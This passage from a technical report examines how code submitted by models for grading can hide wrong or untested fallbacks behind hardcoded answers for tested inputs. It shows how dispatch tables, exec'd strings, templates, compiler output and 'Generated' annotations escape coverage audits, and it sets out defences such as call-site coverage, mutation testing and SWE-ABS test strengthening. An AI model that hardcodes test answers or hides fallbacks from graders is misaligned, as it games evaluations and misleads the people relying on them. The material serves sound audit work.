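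The eleven projects have 51,382 branch outcomes, and their tests cover 32,944 of them. Veritas sorted the covered outcomes as follows:

| Result of reversing the decision | Outcomes | Share of covered outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| a test fails | 26,280 | 79.8% |
| the route changes but no test fails | 5,999 | 18.2% |
| unresolved, usually because the run doesn't finish | 665 | 2.0% |

The share of outcomes that could change without any test failing ranged from 5.4% in commons-csv to 25.0% in jfreechart. Even among the 2,609 methods with complete branch coverage, 867 (33.2%) had at least one such outcome. For example, one method in commons-cli builds a text description of a command-line option. The tests cover all eight of its branch outcomes, but seven can change unnoticed because the tests check only that the text exists and begins with a certain prefix.

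Tests can fail to detect a reversed decision even when no assertion is missing. Rahman and colleagues examined 22 such cases, two from each project. Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the explanations, and one of the researchers checked them against the code. In 11 cases, the reversed decision gave the same result for the inputs in the tests, so only a new input could expose it. In two, the change had a visible effect that no assertion checked. In eight, it made no difference to any relevant result, for instance because the decision was only a shortcut. The last case was an artefact of the measurement. Because the sample has equal numbers from each project, it can't show how common each explanation is overall.

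Their own worked example also needs a new input. A Java method, `adjacent`, should return true if two intervals touch without overlapping. The original test uses one pair that touches and one that overlaps. If either comparison for touching ends is forced to be true, the test still passes, because a later check rejects the overlapping pair. Adding a completely separate pair exposes both changes without covering any new branch outcome. It would also catch a more realistic mistake, writing `<=` instead of `==` in one of the comparisons. A tool that adds tests only for uncovered branches would not target this case, which may be why SWE-ABS, a tool for strengthening benchmarks, also writes tests against deliberately broken solutions.

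The unnoticed changes seem to mark weak spots. Rahman and colleagues looked at artificial faults in code controlled by each kind of outcome. In every project, at least one fault escaped the tests at a larger share of locations where a reversal had gone unnoticed than where a test had caught it, by 12.4 to 54.7 percentage points. In jsoup, the shares were 79.2% and 32.3%. This is an association, and some code may be harder to test.

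Veritas works only on Java, but its method is easy to apply by hand to Java versions of the two `count_primes` submissions, counting the same branch outcomes as before:

| Submission and tests | Outcomes covered | A test fails | No test fails | Run doesn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original, with n = 10, 20, 100 and 1000 | 6 of 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| `KNOWN.get`, with the grading tests | 4 of 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

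In each row, one run didn't finish because the reversal made the loop run forever. In the `KNOWN.get` version, the other three reversals change what `slow` computes but never what `count_primes` returns, so the method shows that the result of `slow` is discarded. However, a correct `slow` would give the same row, because its result would also go unused in the tests.

The original submission looks almost perfect by this measure, but it is still wrong at n = 122. Forcing the condition on line 5 to be true makes the function count every number from 2 to 19, which a test at n = 20 catches. The actual fault affects only 63 numbers below 1,000, including 121 and 143, and the loop doesn't reach any of them at n = 20.

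## Fallbacks selected at run time by dynamic dispatch

Most of the fallbacks so far have come after an `if`, which has two outcomes for a coverage tool to count. A program can also reach a fallback through dynamic dispatch, where it chooses at run time which function or method a call executes. Whichever one it chooses, the same line makes the call and execution returns to the same place, so a tool such as coverage.py has no branch outcomes to count for that choice.

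### Four ways to choose without an `if`

In these examples, `general(n)` is a separate function that contains the five lines of the original faulty fallback, and `KNOWN` is the same table as before. A model could store a small function for each tested input and use `general` as the default:

```python
HANDLERS = {10: lambda n: 4, 100: lambda n: 25, 1000: lambda n: 168}

def count_primes(n):
    return HANDLERS.get(n, general)(n)
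```

The grading tests run 4 of the 9 lines in this file, the same as for the original submission. But they take 0 of 4 branch outcomes instead of 1 of 6, because the only remaining decisions are inside `general`. If `general` contained only `return 0`, the tests would run 4 of 5 lines and there would be no branch outcomes. If the default were a lambda on the `return` line, line coverage would be complete too, as with a one-line conditional.

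The general behaviour can also be in a base class, with a subclass that overrides it for special cases:

```python
class Limit:
    def __init__(self, n):
        self.n = n
    def count(self):
        return general(self.n)

class Tabulated(Limit):
    def count(self):
        return KNOWN[self.n]

def count_primes(limit):
    return limit.count()
```

If every test supplies a `Tabulated` object, line coverage shows that the bodies of `Limit.count` and `general` never ran. Branch coverage doesn't record the choice between the two `count` methods. If other code uses an `if` to choose which class to instantiate, branch coverage reports the missing outcome there, perhaps in another file. If the tests create the objects themselves, branch coverage doesn't report a missing outcome anywhere.

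Python can also choose a function by the type of its first argument. Langa (2013), in *PEP 443*, proposed the `singledispatch` decorator for this. Suppose the task allows any real number as the limit, and `exact` is a function that counts correctly for whole numbers:

```python
@singledispatch
def count_primes(limit):
    return exact(int(limit))

@count_primes.register(int)
def _(limit):
    return exact(limit)
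```

The decorated function is the default, which Python uses when it finds no better match for the argument's type. Tests that use only whole numbers never run its one line, and again the function has no branch that they could miss. The default is wrong because `int` rounds the limit down. For a limit of 11.5, the function counts the primes below 11 and returns 4 instead of 5.

A grader can check this form without running the default. `count_primes.registry` lists every implementation, and `count_primes.dispatch(float)` returns the one Python would choose for a `float`. A test may call an implementation directly, since `register` returns the plain function, but that covers its lines without showing that dispatch would ever choose it.

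Finally, the fast routine can be in a `try` block and the general one in the exception handler:

```python
def count_primes(n):
    try:
        return KNOWN[n]
    except KeyError:
        return general(n)
```

After the grading tests run, coverage.py lists the last two lines and the body of `general` as missing. It reports no missing branch for the handler. This matches coverage.py's own test suite, where a simple `try` statement has no missing branches whether or not its handler runs.

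In all four forms, line coverage shows that the fallback never ran, as long as the fallback has lines of its own. But the coverage report doesn't connect those lines to the call that should select them, so an unexecuted `general` can look like an ordinary unused helper.

### Why tools disagree about exception handlers

JaCoCo doesn't count jumps into exception handlers as branches either, and Rahman and colleagues leave them out of their measurements. Marc Hoffmann, a JaCoCo developer, told a user in November 2025 that almost any bytecode instruction can throw an exception, so almost every instruction has a possible route to a handler or out of the method. A probe after each one, he said, would make the tool too slow for most projects.

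In *Visualizing exceptions*, the user, Paljak (2025), reported the problem described earlier, in which code interrupted by an exception looks unexecuted. Hoffmann replied that JaCoCo cannot record an instruction that started but didn't finish. In a Java version of the `try` example, a test at n = 20 alone could therefore show the handler as executed and the failed lookup as unexecuted.

C++ reports can follow the opposite convention. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for gcovr, which produces reports from gcov's data, describes branches that a program takes only when an exception occurs, typically from a function call into a handler. gcovr counts these branches unless the user sets `--exclude-throw-branches`. An unexecuted handler can then appear as a missed branch, but so can many calls that never threw an exception during the tests. A grader who sets the option to reduce these extra misses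 should check the handlers' lines separately.

Python's *sys.monitoring* documentation lists an `EXCEPTION_HANDLED` event. A tool that listens for it receives the code that handled the exception, the position and the exception itself. This shows both that the handler ran and which exception triggered it. The exception matters when a handler catches every kind, because a bug in the fast routine could trigger the handler on an input that the fast routine was supposed to handle.

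### When other callers cover the fallback

A general function can have complete coverage even though the call under examination never selects it. Suppose the submission provides three functions that share a table of handlers:

```python
def ten(n): return 4
def hundred(n): return 25
def thousand(n): return 168

HANDLERS = {10: ten, 100: hundred, 1000: thousand}

def pick(n):
    return HANDLERS.get(n, general)

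def count_primes(n):
    return pick(n)(n)

def prime_share(n):
    return pick(n)(n) / n

def count_below_square(m):
    return pick(m * m)(m * m)
```

The tests call `count_primes` with 10, 100 and 1000 as usual, and check that `prime_share(20)` is 0.4 and `count_below_square(10)` is 25. All five tests pass with 100% line and branch coverage, although `count_primes` never uses `general` in any of them. The coverage is complete because `prime_share(20)` runs every line of `general` and takes all four of its branch outcomes.

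The test of `prime_share` gives some evidence about `general`, because it checks a result that depends on `general`, but it doesn't test the call in `count_primes`. If the model had written `pick(n)(n - 1)` there, the three special-case functions would ignore the wrong argument and every test would still pass. But `count_primes(20)` would return 7 instead of 8, because `general` would stop before reaching 19.

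Summing coverage over all callers hides this gap. An audit like that of Yao and colleagues could also easily miss it, because their list of unexecuted branches includes exception handlers and `switch` arms but not the possible targets of a call. Since `general` has been executed, nothing in it would be listed.

Automatic test generation has the same problem. *On the Effectiveness of Modular Testing in EvoSuite* (2026) describes a Java method, `stripString`, that reached 100% branch coverage although the generated tests called it directly only once. One side of a condition ran only because another method, `getPrice`, called `stripString`. The paper's modified version of EvoSuite, a tool that generates Java tests, counts a branch as covered only if the chain of calls began at the method under test. A grader could similarly count the lines of `general` only when the chain passes through `count_primes`.

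### Counting pairs of call site and target

Research on testing object-oriented programs offers a more general remedy, which is to record each pair of a call site and the target it selected. A call site is a particular place in the code that makes a call. Rountev, Milanova and Ryder, in *Fragment Class Analysis for Testing of Polymorphism in Java Software*, built a coverage tool that does this for Java. Let C be the set of call sites with more than one possible target, T(c) the set of possible targets at site c, and O(c) the set of targets that the tests selected there. Then

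call-site and target coverage = Σ |O(c)| / Σ |T(c)|,

where both sums run over every c in C. For the three functions above, the pairs are:

| Call site | `ten` | `hundred` | `thousand` | `general` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `count_primes` | selected | selected | selected | not selected |
| `prime_share` | not selected | not selected | not selected | selected |
| `count_below_square` | impossible | selected | impossible | not selected |

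The tests selected 5 of the 12 pairs (42%). They selected each target at least once, so counting only targets would give 4 of 4. For a grader, the cell for `count_primes` and `general` matters more than the percentage, because that pair is the fallback in question.

Two of the 12 pairs are infeasible because neither 10 nor 1000 is a perfect square. Without them, coverage is 5 of 10. If a tool counted them, even tests that covered every feasible pair would reach only 10 of 12, or 83%.

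Rountev and colleagues measured coverage of both target methods and receiver classes (the classes of the objects receiving the calls). The two counts differ when a subclass inherits a method. If class A defines a method, B overrides it and C inherits A's version, there are two possible target methods but three possible receiver classes. Counting receiver classes is stricter and would show if the tests had never run an inherited fallback on a C object.

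The paper's main example is a station that sends messages over a link and switches to a priority link after ten messages. The tests send exactly ten, so the switch happens but no message goes over the new link. The tests also have the station report its status over a normal link but never over a secure one. Statement and branch coverage of the station's class are both 100%, but each of the two call sites has dispatched to only one of its two possible classes. Covering the missing cases requires an eleventh message and a call that makes the reporting link secure.

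### Estimating the possible targets

A test run shows which targets a call selected, but the denominator includes every target the call could have selected. No tool can work these out exactly for every program, so tools have to estimate them. For the Python example, a reasonable estimate is every function in `HANDLERS` plus the default, which gives four targets at each site and includes the two impossible pairs. Seeing that `count_below_square` can't select `ten` takes some arithmetic.

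In Java, the simplest estimate includes every subclass of the variable's declared type. The station package has four kinds of link, so the estimate includes four classes at each site. Only two are feasible, so coverage could never exceed 50%. Rapid Type Analysis keeps only the classes that reachable code creates, which leaves three. Andersen's analysis tracks which objects each variable may refer to, and here it finds exactly the two feasible classes.

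To measure how much this matters, Rountev and colleagues chose eight testing tasks from four Java packages. Two of them independently examined the code and wrote tests to cover every class that each call could really use. They then calculated the coverage that a tool would report for these complete tests. For four of the tasks, receiver-class coverage was:

| Task | All subclasses | Rapid Type Analysis | Andersen's analysis |
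|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP files | 31% | 45% | 100% |
| complex numbers | 76% | 76% | 98% |
| paragraphs in PDF documents | 10% | 32% | 87% |
| lists in PDF documents | 5% | 18% | 62% |

The correct figure in every cell is 100%. Andersen's analysis reached it in four of the eight tasks and took at most 36 seconds on a 360 MHz computer. Still, a low percentage can result from a poor estimate as well as poor tests, so a grader should check that an unselected target is feasible before treating it as a gap. Here, `general` is feasible because `count_primes` selects it for any n outside the table.

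Estimates can also be too small. *Dissecting Software Graphs* (2026) explains that analyses of source code often list extra targets for indirect calls to avoid leaving out a real one. In practice they still miss some. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (2026) looks for the causes by comparing such an analysis with a recorded execution and finding calls that appear only in the recording. A grader who finds such a call should add the pair to T(c), since the recording shows that the call can happen.

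### Whether testing more targets finds more faults

Alexander and Offutt's *Coupling-based Testing of O-O Programs* (2004) studies pairs of calls on the same object, where the first call sets a variable and the second uses it. A subclass might override the first method without setting the variable. The general second method, which the subclass inherits, would then use a missing or outdated value, even though each method might look correct on its own.

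They inserted 899 faults of five kinds into ten programs and compared four standards for choosing tests:

| What the tests had to cover | Number of tests | Average share of faults found |
|---|---|---|
| every branch | 23 | 12% |
| every pair of calls | 26 | 37% |
| every pair of calls with every relevant class | 55 | 63% |
| the same, for every place that sets or first uses a shared variable | 817 | 82% |

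A class is relevant if it is the declared type or overrides one of the two methods. Adding this requirement raised the detection rate from 37% to 63% but roughly doubled the number of tests. These averages weight each kind of fault equally, although one kind had 12 examples and another 356. Of all 899 faults, branch coverage found about 17%, pairs with every relevant class about 40%, and the strictest standard about 74%.

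The experiment's design also favoured the stricter standards. The faults were in the class hierarchy rather than in the method that made the calls, so tests chosen to cover that method's branches could miss the faulty code. Five of the ten programs were examples written for the study. The results support checking every target of a call, but they provide little evidence of how often a model's untested fallback is wrong.

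### Recording which target a call selects

Python's monitoring interface provides enough information to collect the pairs. Its `CALL` event gives a tool the code that makes the call, the position within that code and the function it is about to call:

```python
import sys

mon = sys.monitoring
pairs = set()

def on_call(code, offset, target, arg0):
    name = getattr(target, "__qualname__", "?")
    pairs.add((code.co_filename, code.co_qualname, offset, name))

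mon.use_tool_id(mon.PROFILER_ID, "call pairs")
mon.register_callback(mon.PROFILER_ID, mon.events.CALL, on_call)
mon.set_events(mon.PROFILER_ID, mon.events.CALL)
```

A grader would run this before the tests and then keep only the pairs from the submission's files. For `count_primes`, the set would contain `ten`, `hundred` and `thousand`, but not `general`. A line coverage tool can switch an event off after its first occurrence, but this recorder shouldn't, because the next call from the same place may select another target.

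With `singledispatch`, the submission's code calls a wrapper inside Python's standard library, which calls the chosen implementation. The recorder therefore lists the wrapper as the caller, and the grader has to look further up the call stack to find the original call site.

The per-test contexts in coverage.py, described earlier, are a simpler option. In the example above, the lines of `general` would appear only under the test of `prime_share`, which reveals the gap in `count_primes`. According to pytest-cov's *Contexts* page, each label also shows whether the code ran during a test's setup, its main part or its cleanup, so a call to `general` during setup won't look like part of the test itself.

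But contexts don't distinguish call sites within a test. If one test called both `count_primes(10)` and `prime_share(20)`, the lines of `general` would be labeled with that test, and you couldn't tell from the label which function had selected `general`. Real test suites can be more complicated. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026) presents a benchmark with questions for models about what happens when test suites run, including whether different tests activate different dispatch targets. In one example, the tests of a program called Pybamm call the same `solve` method with two different solvers.

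Call tracing can miss pairs too. *FlakyGuard* (2025) describes a tool that repairs unreliable tests and adds logging code to Go programs to record each function's caller. When a function starts in a new goroutine (Go's lightweight version of a thread), the call stack no longer includes the function that started it. FlakyGuard reconnects the two by name, which sometimes creates a false link, and it can't recover the caller if an external library started the goroutine. Only around 0.2% of the code it was used on started goroutines that way. But if a submission runs its fallback in the background, a missing pair isn't enough to show that the call never selected the fallback.

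## Fallbacks in generated code

Generated code is the output of a program such as a build tool, so the source file doesn't contain it in the form that runs. A coverage tool records the code that runs, while a grader reads the code the model wrote, so someone has to map one to the other. If the mapping is wrong, a fallback can be incorrectly marked as executed or unexecuted, or left out of the count.

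### Source text in a string

Python can run a string as a program. Suppose the model submitted this file, `solution.py`:

```python
KNOWN = {10: 4, 100: 25, 1000: 168}

SOURCE = """
def count_primes(n):
    if n in KNOWN:
        return KNOWN[n]
    count = 0
    for k in range(2, n):
        if all(k == d or k % d for d in (2, 3, 5, 7)):
            count += 1
    return count
"""

exec(SOURCE)
```

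The function behaves exactly like the original, and the grading tests again run only the first two lines of its body. But coverage.py finds only three statements in this file: the table, the string and the call to `exec`. All three run at import, so the report shows 100% coverage and no branches. An audit that uses branch coverage to find ghost branches, like that of Yao and colleagues, would report none.

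Python attaches a file name to every piece of compiled code, and code from a plain `exec` gets the name `<string>`. Coverage.py never traces code whose file name starts with `<`, because it would have no file to report on afterwards, so it does not count a fallback in such a string. Debian's *inorout.py*, a copy of the relevant module from version 7.8.2, has this rule, and the release notes in NewReleases' *pypi coverage 7.16.0* (2026) mention no change to it.

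Giving the text a real file name brings it back. In an audit copy, the grader can replace the last line of `solution.py` with this:

```python
from pathlib import Path

path = Path("generated/count_primes_gen.py").resolve()
path.parent.mkdir(exist_ok=True)
path.write_text(SOURCE)
exec(compile(SOURCE, str(path), "exec"))
```

The report now has a second file with 8 executable lines and 6 branch outcomes. The grading tests run three lines and take one branch outcome, so coverage.py reports (3 + 1) / (8 + 6), or 29%, and lists lines 5 to 9 as missing. These lines are the fallback, which is on lines 7 to 11 of `solution.py` because the text starts two lines further down there. In 2021, a commenter in Lightrun's *code executed by exec excluded from coverage*, a repost of a coverage.py issue, fixed missing coverage by making the same switch from plain `exec` to `compile` with a file name.

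The file containing the generated code has to exist on disk, because coverage.py reads source text only from ordinary files and zip archives. Python's debugger can also read source text from an object in memory, and *Breakpoints in generated Python code* (hauntsaninja, 2024) relies on this to give generated code a name that matches no file. The name includes a hash of the text. A hash is worth including when using coverage.py too, because it stores executed lines by file name and line number. If two generated functions shared a file name, running line 5 of one would mark line 5 of the other as executed.

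The name must also differ from that of the module that calls `exec`. If the last part matches, as with `generated/solution.py` and `solution.py`, coverage.py treats them as the same file in different places and records the generated lines under the module's `solution.py`. Running line 4 of the string would then mark line 4 of the module as covered, even if that line was a fallback that never ran.

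### Copies that run in place of the original

Sometimes Python runs a source file's text under another name. In an example by mattbennett (2015), a script ran a one-line file through `exec`. The line printed its message, but the report gave the file 0% coverage. The file was listed because the option `--source .` makes coverage.py include every Python file in the project, even those it did not record running. A fallback run this way would look unexecuted.

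*Debugging TensorFlow coverage* (Batchelder, 2019) describes a less obvious case, in which coverage.py marked a line in a user's machine learning model as unexecuted even though the line printed output during a test. TensorFlow, the library running the model, had translated the function into a temporary Python file and run that instead. The file was overwritten during the test and gone by the end, so Batchelder recovered the translated code from Python's cache of source lines. The coverage report was correct that the original function never ran, but a grader who took this as evidence of an untested fallback would have been wrong.

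Coverage.py can also trace a temporary file, then stop with the error "No source for code" because it can't find the file when producing the report. Lightrun's *numba 055 breaks compatibility with coverage* reproduces an example in which Numba, a compiler for numerical Python, gave generated code the name of a Python file that didn't exist. Coverage.py's *Messages* suggests several settings that avoid the error, including `ignore_errors` and leaving the temporary directory out of the report. These settings are sensible for a library's internal code, but they would leave the submission's fallback out of the count if the missing file contained it.

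A submission might build its function's source code as a list of lines, ending with `lines.append("    return general(n)")`. The coverage report marks this statement as executed because it runs when the program creates the function. A grader who skims the report could easily think that the fallback had run, although the program had only added the call to the function's source code.

The D programming language can produce the reverse, because it can run ordinary functions during compilation and insert the code they return into the program. A programmer in the forum thread *Code coverage during CTFE* (2015) found such functions marked as uncovered, because nothing called them again at run time.

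### Templates and macros

A C++ template is a pattern from which the compiler generates a separate function for each type or value that the program uses. Each generated function is an instantiation. Suppose the task allows both whole and fractional limits, `exact` counts correctly for whole numbers, and the model writes:

```cpp
template <typename T>
int count_primes(T n) {
    if (n == 10) return 4;
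    if (n == 100) return 25;
    if (n == 1000) return 168;
    int limit = n;
    return exact(limit);
}
```

The tests call it with the fractional type `double` at 10.0, 100.0 and 1000.0, and with the whole number 20. All four pass, and together they run every line. But no test runs the last two lines of the `double` version, which wrongly round fractional limits down, as the default in the `singledispatch` example did.

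Only some coverage reports show the gap. LLVM's `llvm-cov show` command prints a combined view of the template and, by default, a separate view of each instantiation. In an example from LLVM's documentation, a loop has a count of 22 in the combined view and 11 in the view for whole numbers. The last two lines of `count_primes` would have a count of 1 in the combined view and 0 in the view for `double`. The shorter `llvm-cov report` omits instantiation statistics unless the grader adds `-show-instantiation-summary`. Its function coverage can also make an unexecuted fallback look covered, because Clang counts a function as executed if any of its instantiations ran.

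A template can also hide its fallback completely:

```cpp
template <int N> int count_primes() { return 0; }

template <> int count_primes<10>()   { return 4; }
template <> int count_primes<100>()  { return 25; }
template <> int count_primes<1000>() { return 168; }
```

The first line is the general fallback, and it's a stub. The other three are special cases for exactly 10, 100 and 1000. If the tests use only those values, the compiler never generates a function from the first line, and the coverage report shows three out of three functions executed. An answer to Klinkovský's question, *I'm starting to work with llvm-cov*, explains that Clang emits no code for a template that nothing uses. LLVM's *Source-Based Coverage does not report uninstantiated templates as "untested"* (2023) reports the same omission as a bug.

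The grader can restore the fallback to the count by adding `template int count_primes<20>();` to the end of the audit copy. This forces the compiler to generate the function for 20 without running it, so the function should appear in the report with a count of zero.

Macros pool their counts in a similar way. The C++ preprocessor pastes a macro's text into the program wherever its name appears. LLVM's example defines `BAR(x)` as `((x) || (x))` and uses it in a loop from 0 to 9, in two instantiations. The counts beside the definition show that the first `x` ran 20 times and the second only twice, once in each instantiation, when the loop variable was 0. If two functions used a macro with a special case and a fallback, and only one function reached the fallback, the counts at the definition wouldn't show which one, so the fallback could look covered for both. The option `-show-expansions`,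 which is off by default, prints the macro's counts at each use.

### JavaScript and TypeScript after compilation

A TypeScript version of the function might consist of one line:

```typescript
return KNOWN[n] ?? general(n);
```

The `??` operator returns its left side unless that is null or undefined, in which case it returns the right side. Older versions of JavaScript don't have this operator, so the TypeScript compiler can turn the line into:

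```javascript
return (_a = KNOWN[n]) !== null && _a !== void 0 ? _a : general(n);
```

If a tool counts each operand of `??` and `&&`, and each side of `? :`, as a branch outcome, the grading tests cover one of the two outcomes in the original line and three of the four in the compiled line. They cover three because looking up a known value evaluates both comparisons and then selects `_a`. Compilation therefore raises branch coverage from 50% to 75%, although the tests still never call `general`. Line coverage is 100% in both versions.

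A source map connects each position in the compiled code to a position in the original. It can link the four counts to the TypeScript line, but it doesn't combine them into the original two. The compiler may also add helper functions for features that older JavaScript lacks. Their untaken branches can appear as coverage gaps even though the model didn't write them, which makes executed code look partly unexecuted. If the map comes from an earlier build, counts can be assigned to the wrong lines, and a fallback can look covered or uncovered regardless of whether it ran.

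Compiling for a recent version of JavaScript keeps `??` intact and avoids most of these additions. The grader should also build the code and its source map together, and check the compiled line before drawing a conclusion from a missing branch.

### Bytecode that the compiler adds

Java compilers also add branches that aren't in the source code. For a `switch` on strings, the compiled code typically compares hashes first and then the strings themselves. The bytecode therefore has a branch for when two different strings have the same hash, and ordinary tests almost never take that branch. Without a filter, every such `switch` would appear to have gaps in coverage.

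Rahman and colleagues follow JaCoCo in leaving out jumps that the compiler generates for string switches, `assert` statements, enums and synthetic methods (methods that the compiler adds). Their tool, Veritas, also reports how many jumps each filter removes, so a user can notice if a filter removes an unexpected number.

Filters mostly make a report more accurate, but they can remove a real fallback from the count. Java compilers usually put the body of a lambda into a synthetic method, so a tool that filtered every synthetic method would miss a fallback written as a lambda. Veritas also leaves out the arms of a `switch`, so it records no separate branch outcome for a fallback under `default:`. JaCoCo also skips methods with an annotation whose name contains "Generated", if the annotation survives compilation. A model could put such an annotation on a fallback it wrote itself, which would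 hide the fallback just as the exclusion comments described earlier do.

Compilers can also reverse which outcome of a condition causes a jump. In the `adjacent` method described earlier, Rahman and colleagues found that the bytecode jumps on true for the first condition but on false for the second and third. They therefore record outcomes as "taken" and "fall-through" instead of true and false. A grader that treats every jump as true can report the special case as covered when only the fallback ran, or the reverse.

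### Code that runs on another device

Host coverage, meaning coverage of the code on the main processor, stops where the program hands work to a graphics processor (GPU). Suppose a task asks for a GPU kernel, a function that runs on the GPU, to add up each row of a matrix. The model writes the kernel as text for a separate compiler and supplies this Python wrapper:

```python
def row_sums(x):
    try:
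        return launch_kernel(x)
    except Exception:
        return x.sum(dim=1)
```

If the kernel that the task asked for never compiles, every call silently falls back to the library routine `x.sum`, and tests that check only the sums pass. Coverage.py marks all the wrapper's lines as executed, including the failed launch, because Python started that line before the error occurred. Replacing the library call with an error in the audit copy and rerunning the tests would show that they depend on the fallback.

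Even a working kernel can contain an untested fallback. It might have a fast branch for rows whose length is a multiple of 256 and a general branch for all others. If every test uses rows of 1,024 numbers, the general branch never runs. Coverage.py records the kernel launch but doesn't track lines inside the kernel, so its coverage figures leave out the general branch.

Some tools instead let programmers write the kernel as a Python function, which a compiler such as Triton translates for the GPU. Python never runs the function's body, so Coverage.py lists all of it as unexecuted, even if the GPU ran every line.

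A grader can count how often each branch inside the kernel runs by adding a small array of counters to the audit copy. Each branch increments its own entry, and the program copies the array back to the main processor after the tests. The counting can change the timing, so the grader should compare the numerical results with those of the unmodified kernel and discard any speed measurements.

### Measuring the code that runs

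A submission that generates code needs a few steps in addition to an ordinary instrumented run:

1. Search the submission for calls to `exec` and `eval`, templates, macros, build scripts and kernel source, and note any source files that appear while the tests run.
2. Save each generated text before the program deletes or overwrites it. Keep it inside the measured project, under a name that no other text or module shares.
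3. Run the grading tests on the saved code with a tool that can measure it, and check that the results haven't changed.
4. Mark the general fallback in the generated code and calculate its coverage there, separately for each instantiation.
5. Map the unexecuted lines back to the source that the model wrote.

For the string in `solution.py`, the fifth step only required adding two to each line number. Code assembled from many pieces needs a record of which source line produced each generated line. Cython, which translates Python-like code into C, writes this record as comments in the C file. A copy of Cython's coverage plug-in at CentOS reads the original file name and line number from these comments.

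Web templates need a mapping too. *What files should coverage measure?* (Batchelder, 2012) describes how Jinja, a template tool, compiles HTML files to Python but keeps the HTML file's name, so coverage.py failed to parse the HTML as Python. According to coverage.py's *Plug-in classes*, a plug-in can now handle tracing for a file and map each executed line to a range of lines in another file. A small example in coverage.py's code maps line 4 of a Python file to lines 405 to 407 of its source. The faster `sys.monitoring` method doesn't support plug-ins, so coverage.py uses it by default only for configurations without them.

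Finally, the grader should check the mapping with an input that is certain to reach the fallback, in a separate run so that it doesn't affect the grading tests' data. For the generated `count_primes`, a call with n = 20 should change lines 5 to 9 from missing to executed. If the report doesn't change, the tool isn't recording the fallback's execution, so a report with no gap there isn't evidence that the grading tests ran it.

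## Turning a coverage gap into a test, a verdict or a training signal

A gap in a coverage report shows a grader which code to test next. For the original `count_primes`, the next test needs an input that reaches the fallback and an expected result that doesn't come from the submission.

### Choosing an input

An input reaches the fallback if the task allows it and no special case catches it. Let V(x) mean that the task allows x, and let g₁, …, gₘ be the conditions of the special cases. The grader then needs an x that satisfies

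V(x) ∧ ¬g₁(x) ∧ … ∧ ¬gₘ(x).

`count_primes` has one special case, which covers 10, 100 and 1000, so any other whole number reaches the fallback. The grader has to read the condition from the code, because it could infer the wrong one from the test inputs. For example, 10,000 reaches this fallback, but it wouldn't if the special case covered every power of ten.

| n | Runs the fallback | Function returns | Correct answer |
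|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | no | 168 | 168 |
| 20 | yes | 8 | 8 |
| 122 | yes | 31 | 30 |
| 10,000 | yes | 2,288 | 1,229 |

A grader who wanted only to close the coverage gap might well pick an input like 20. The faulty fallback would pass that test, as it would with every other input up to 121.

There are two ways to do better. One is to read the fallback and ask where it would first go wrong, which here leads to n = 122. The other is to try larger inputs at random, which works even if the grader hasn't spotted the fault:

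```python
import random
from math import isqrt
from solution import KNOWN, count_primes

def reference(n):
    return sum(all(k % d for d in range(2, isqrt(k) + 1))
               for k in range(2, n))

random.seed(1)
for n in random.sample(range(2, 5001), 20):
    if n not in KNOWN:
        assert count_primes(n) == reference(n), n
```

The fallback is wrong on 4,878 of the 4,996 inputs in this range that aren't in the table, so a test on one of those 4,996 inputs, chosen at random, exposes the error 97.6% of the time.

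Random inputs work this well only because the fault affects nearly every large n. If a fault affects a share p of the inputs, m independent random tests find it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. If it affects one input in a thousand, 20 tests have about a 2% chance of finding it. Yao and colleagues therefore have their auditing agent also try boundary cases, such as empty and very large inputs, collections with zero or one element, and repeated calls to the same function. They also recommend property-based testing tools, such as Hypothesis for Python, which generate random inputs and shrink a failing input to a simpler one that still fails. For `count_primes` the shrinking should end at 122, which makes the missing divisor easy to identify.

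### Finding the expected result

The simplest oracle is the reference solution, but a submission can behave differently from it without being wrong. Yao and colleagues cite PatchDiff, which looks for inputs on which a submission and the reference patch behave differently. Its reviewers confirmed only 28.6% of the differing patches they examined as incorrect, and they couldn't judge most of them either way. In the prime-counting task, an input such as 10.5 could easily cause this kind of false alarm.

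Writing tests from the description alone has the opposite weakness, since the test writer may get the expected result wrong. TestJack guards against both problems by checking each test against the description and the reference solution. It can still throw away a valid test if the reference solution lacks something the description requires.

If there is no reference solution, the auditing agent may use an explicit clause of the description, the established behaviour of the existing software, a small independent implementation like the one above, or published values such as the number of primes below 10,000. It has to record which it used.

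Sometimes a general property of the right answer is enough to reveal an error without an oracle. The number of primes below n can't fall as n grows, but `count_primes(999)` returns 231 and `count_primes(1000)` returns 168, so at least one value is wrong. This check works because the table is right and the fallback isn't. Without the table, the fallback's answers would rise steadily and the check would pass.

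### Strengthening the tests before any submission arrives

Benchmark makers can also look for gaps in advance. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, do this with a two-stage system that starts from the reference patch. In the first stage:

1. A language model, GPT-5, writes new tests from the task description, the reference patch and the official tests.
2. The model loosens any test that depends on details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message.
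3. Program slicing finds the lines that are connected to the reference patch.
4. A coverage tool finds which of those lines the tests miss, and the model writes tests for them.

Slicing follows the flow of data through the program. The forward slice contains lines that use variables the patch sets, and the backward slice contains lines that set variables the patch uses. The system follows these links for up to five steps but stays within the same function or class. The relevant lines are

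L_rel = (L_forward ∪ L_backward) ∩ L_executable,

and the coverage figure that the model tries to raise is |L_run ∩ L_rel| / |L_rel|, where L_run is the set of lines that the tests run.

In the second stage, the model writes plausible wrong patches that still pass the official tests, at most two per task. One task was to make a file reader ignore case, including in the word "NO", which marks missing data. The reference patch converts each value to capitals before comparing it. A wrong patch accepts only "NO" and "no", the two spellings in the tests, and would fail on "No". Line coverage can't distinguish these patches because both make the comparison on a single line that every test runs.

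Three language models then vote on whether each such patch is relevant to the task and really behaves differently from the reference. The system writes a test to reject any wrong patch that passes the current tests, and loosens any tests that an equivalent patch fails.

Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The leading agent fell to fifth place, as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, 25 patches had passed without converting a database password to text, because the official test used only a text password.

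They call a task strengthened if the new tests reject at least one patch that used to pass. An ablation, which measures the system with some of its parts removed, shows how much each part contributes:

| Tests in use | Tasks strengthened, of 500 | Average fall in agents' scores |
|---|---|---|
| the model's initial tests | 190 | 10.34 points |
| plus tests for uncovered lines | 198 | 11.30 points |
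| plus tests against wrong patches | 251 | 14.56 points |

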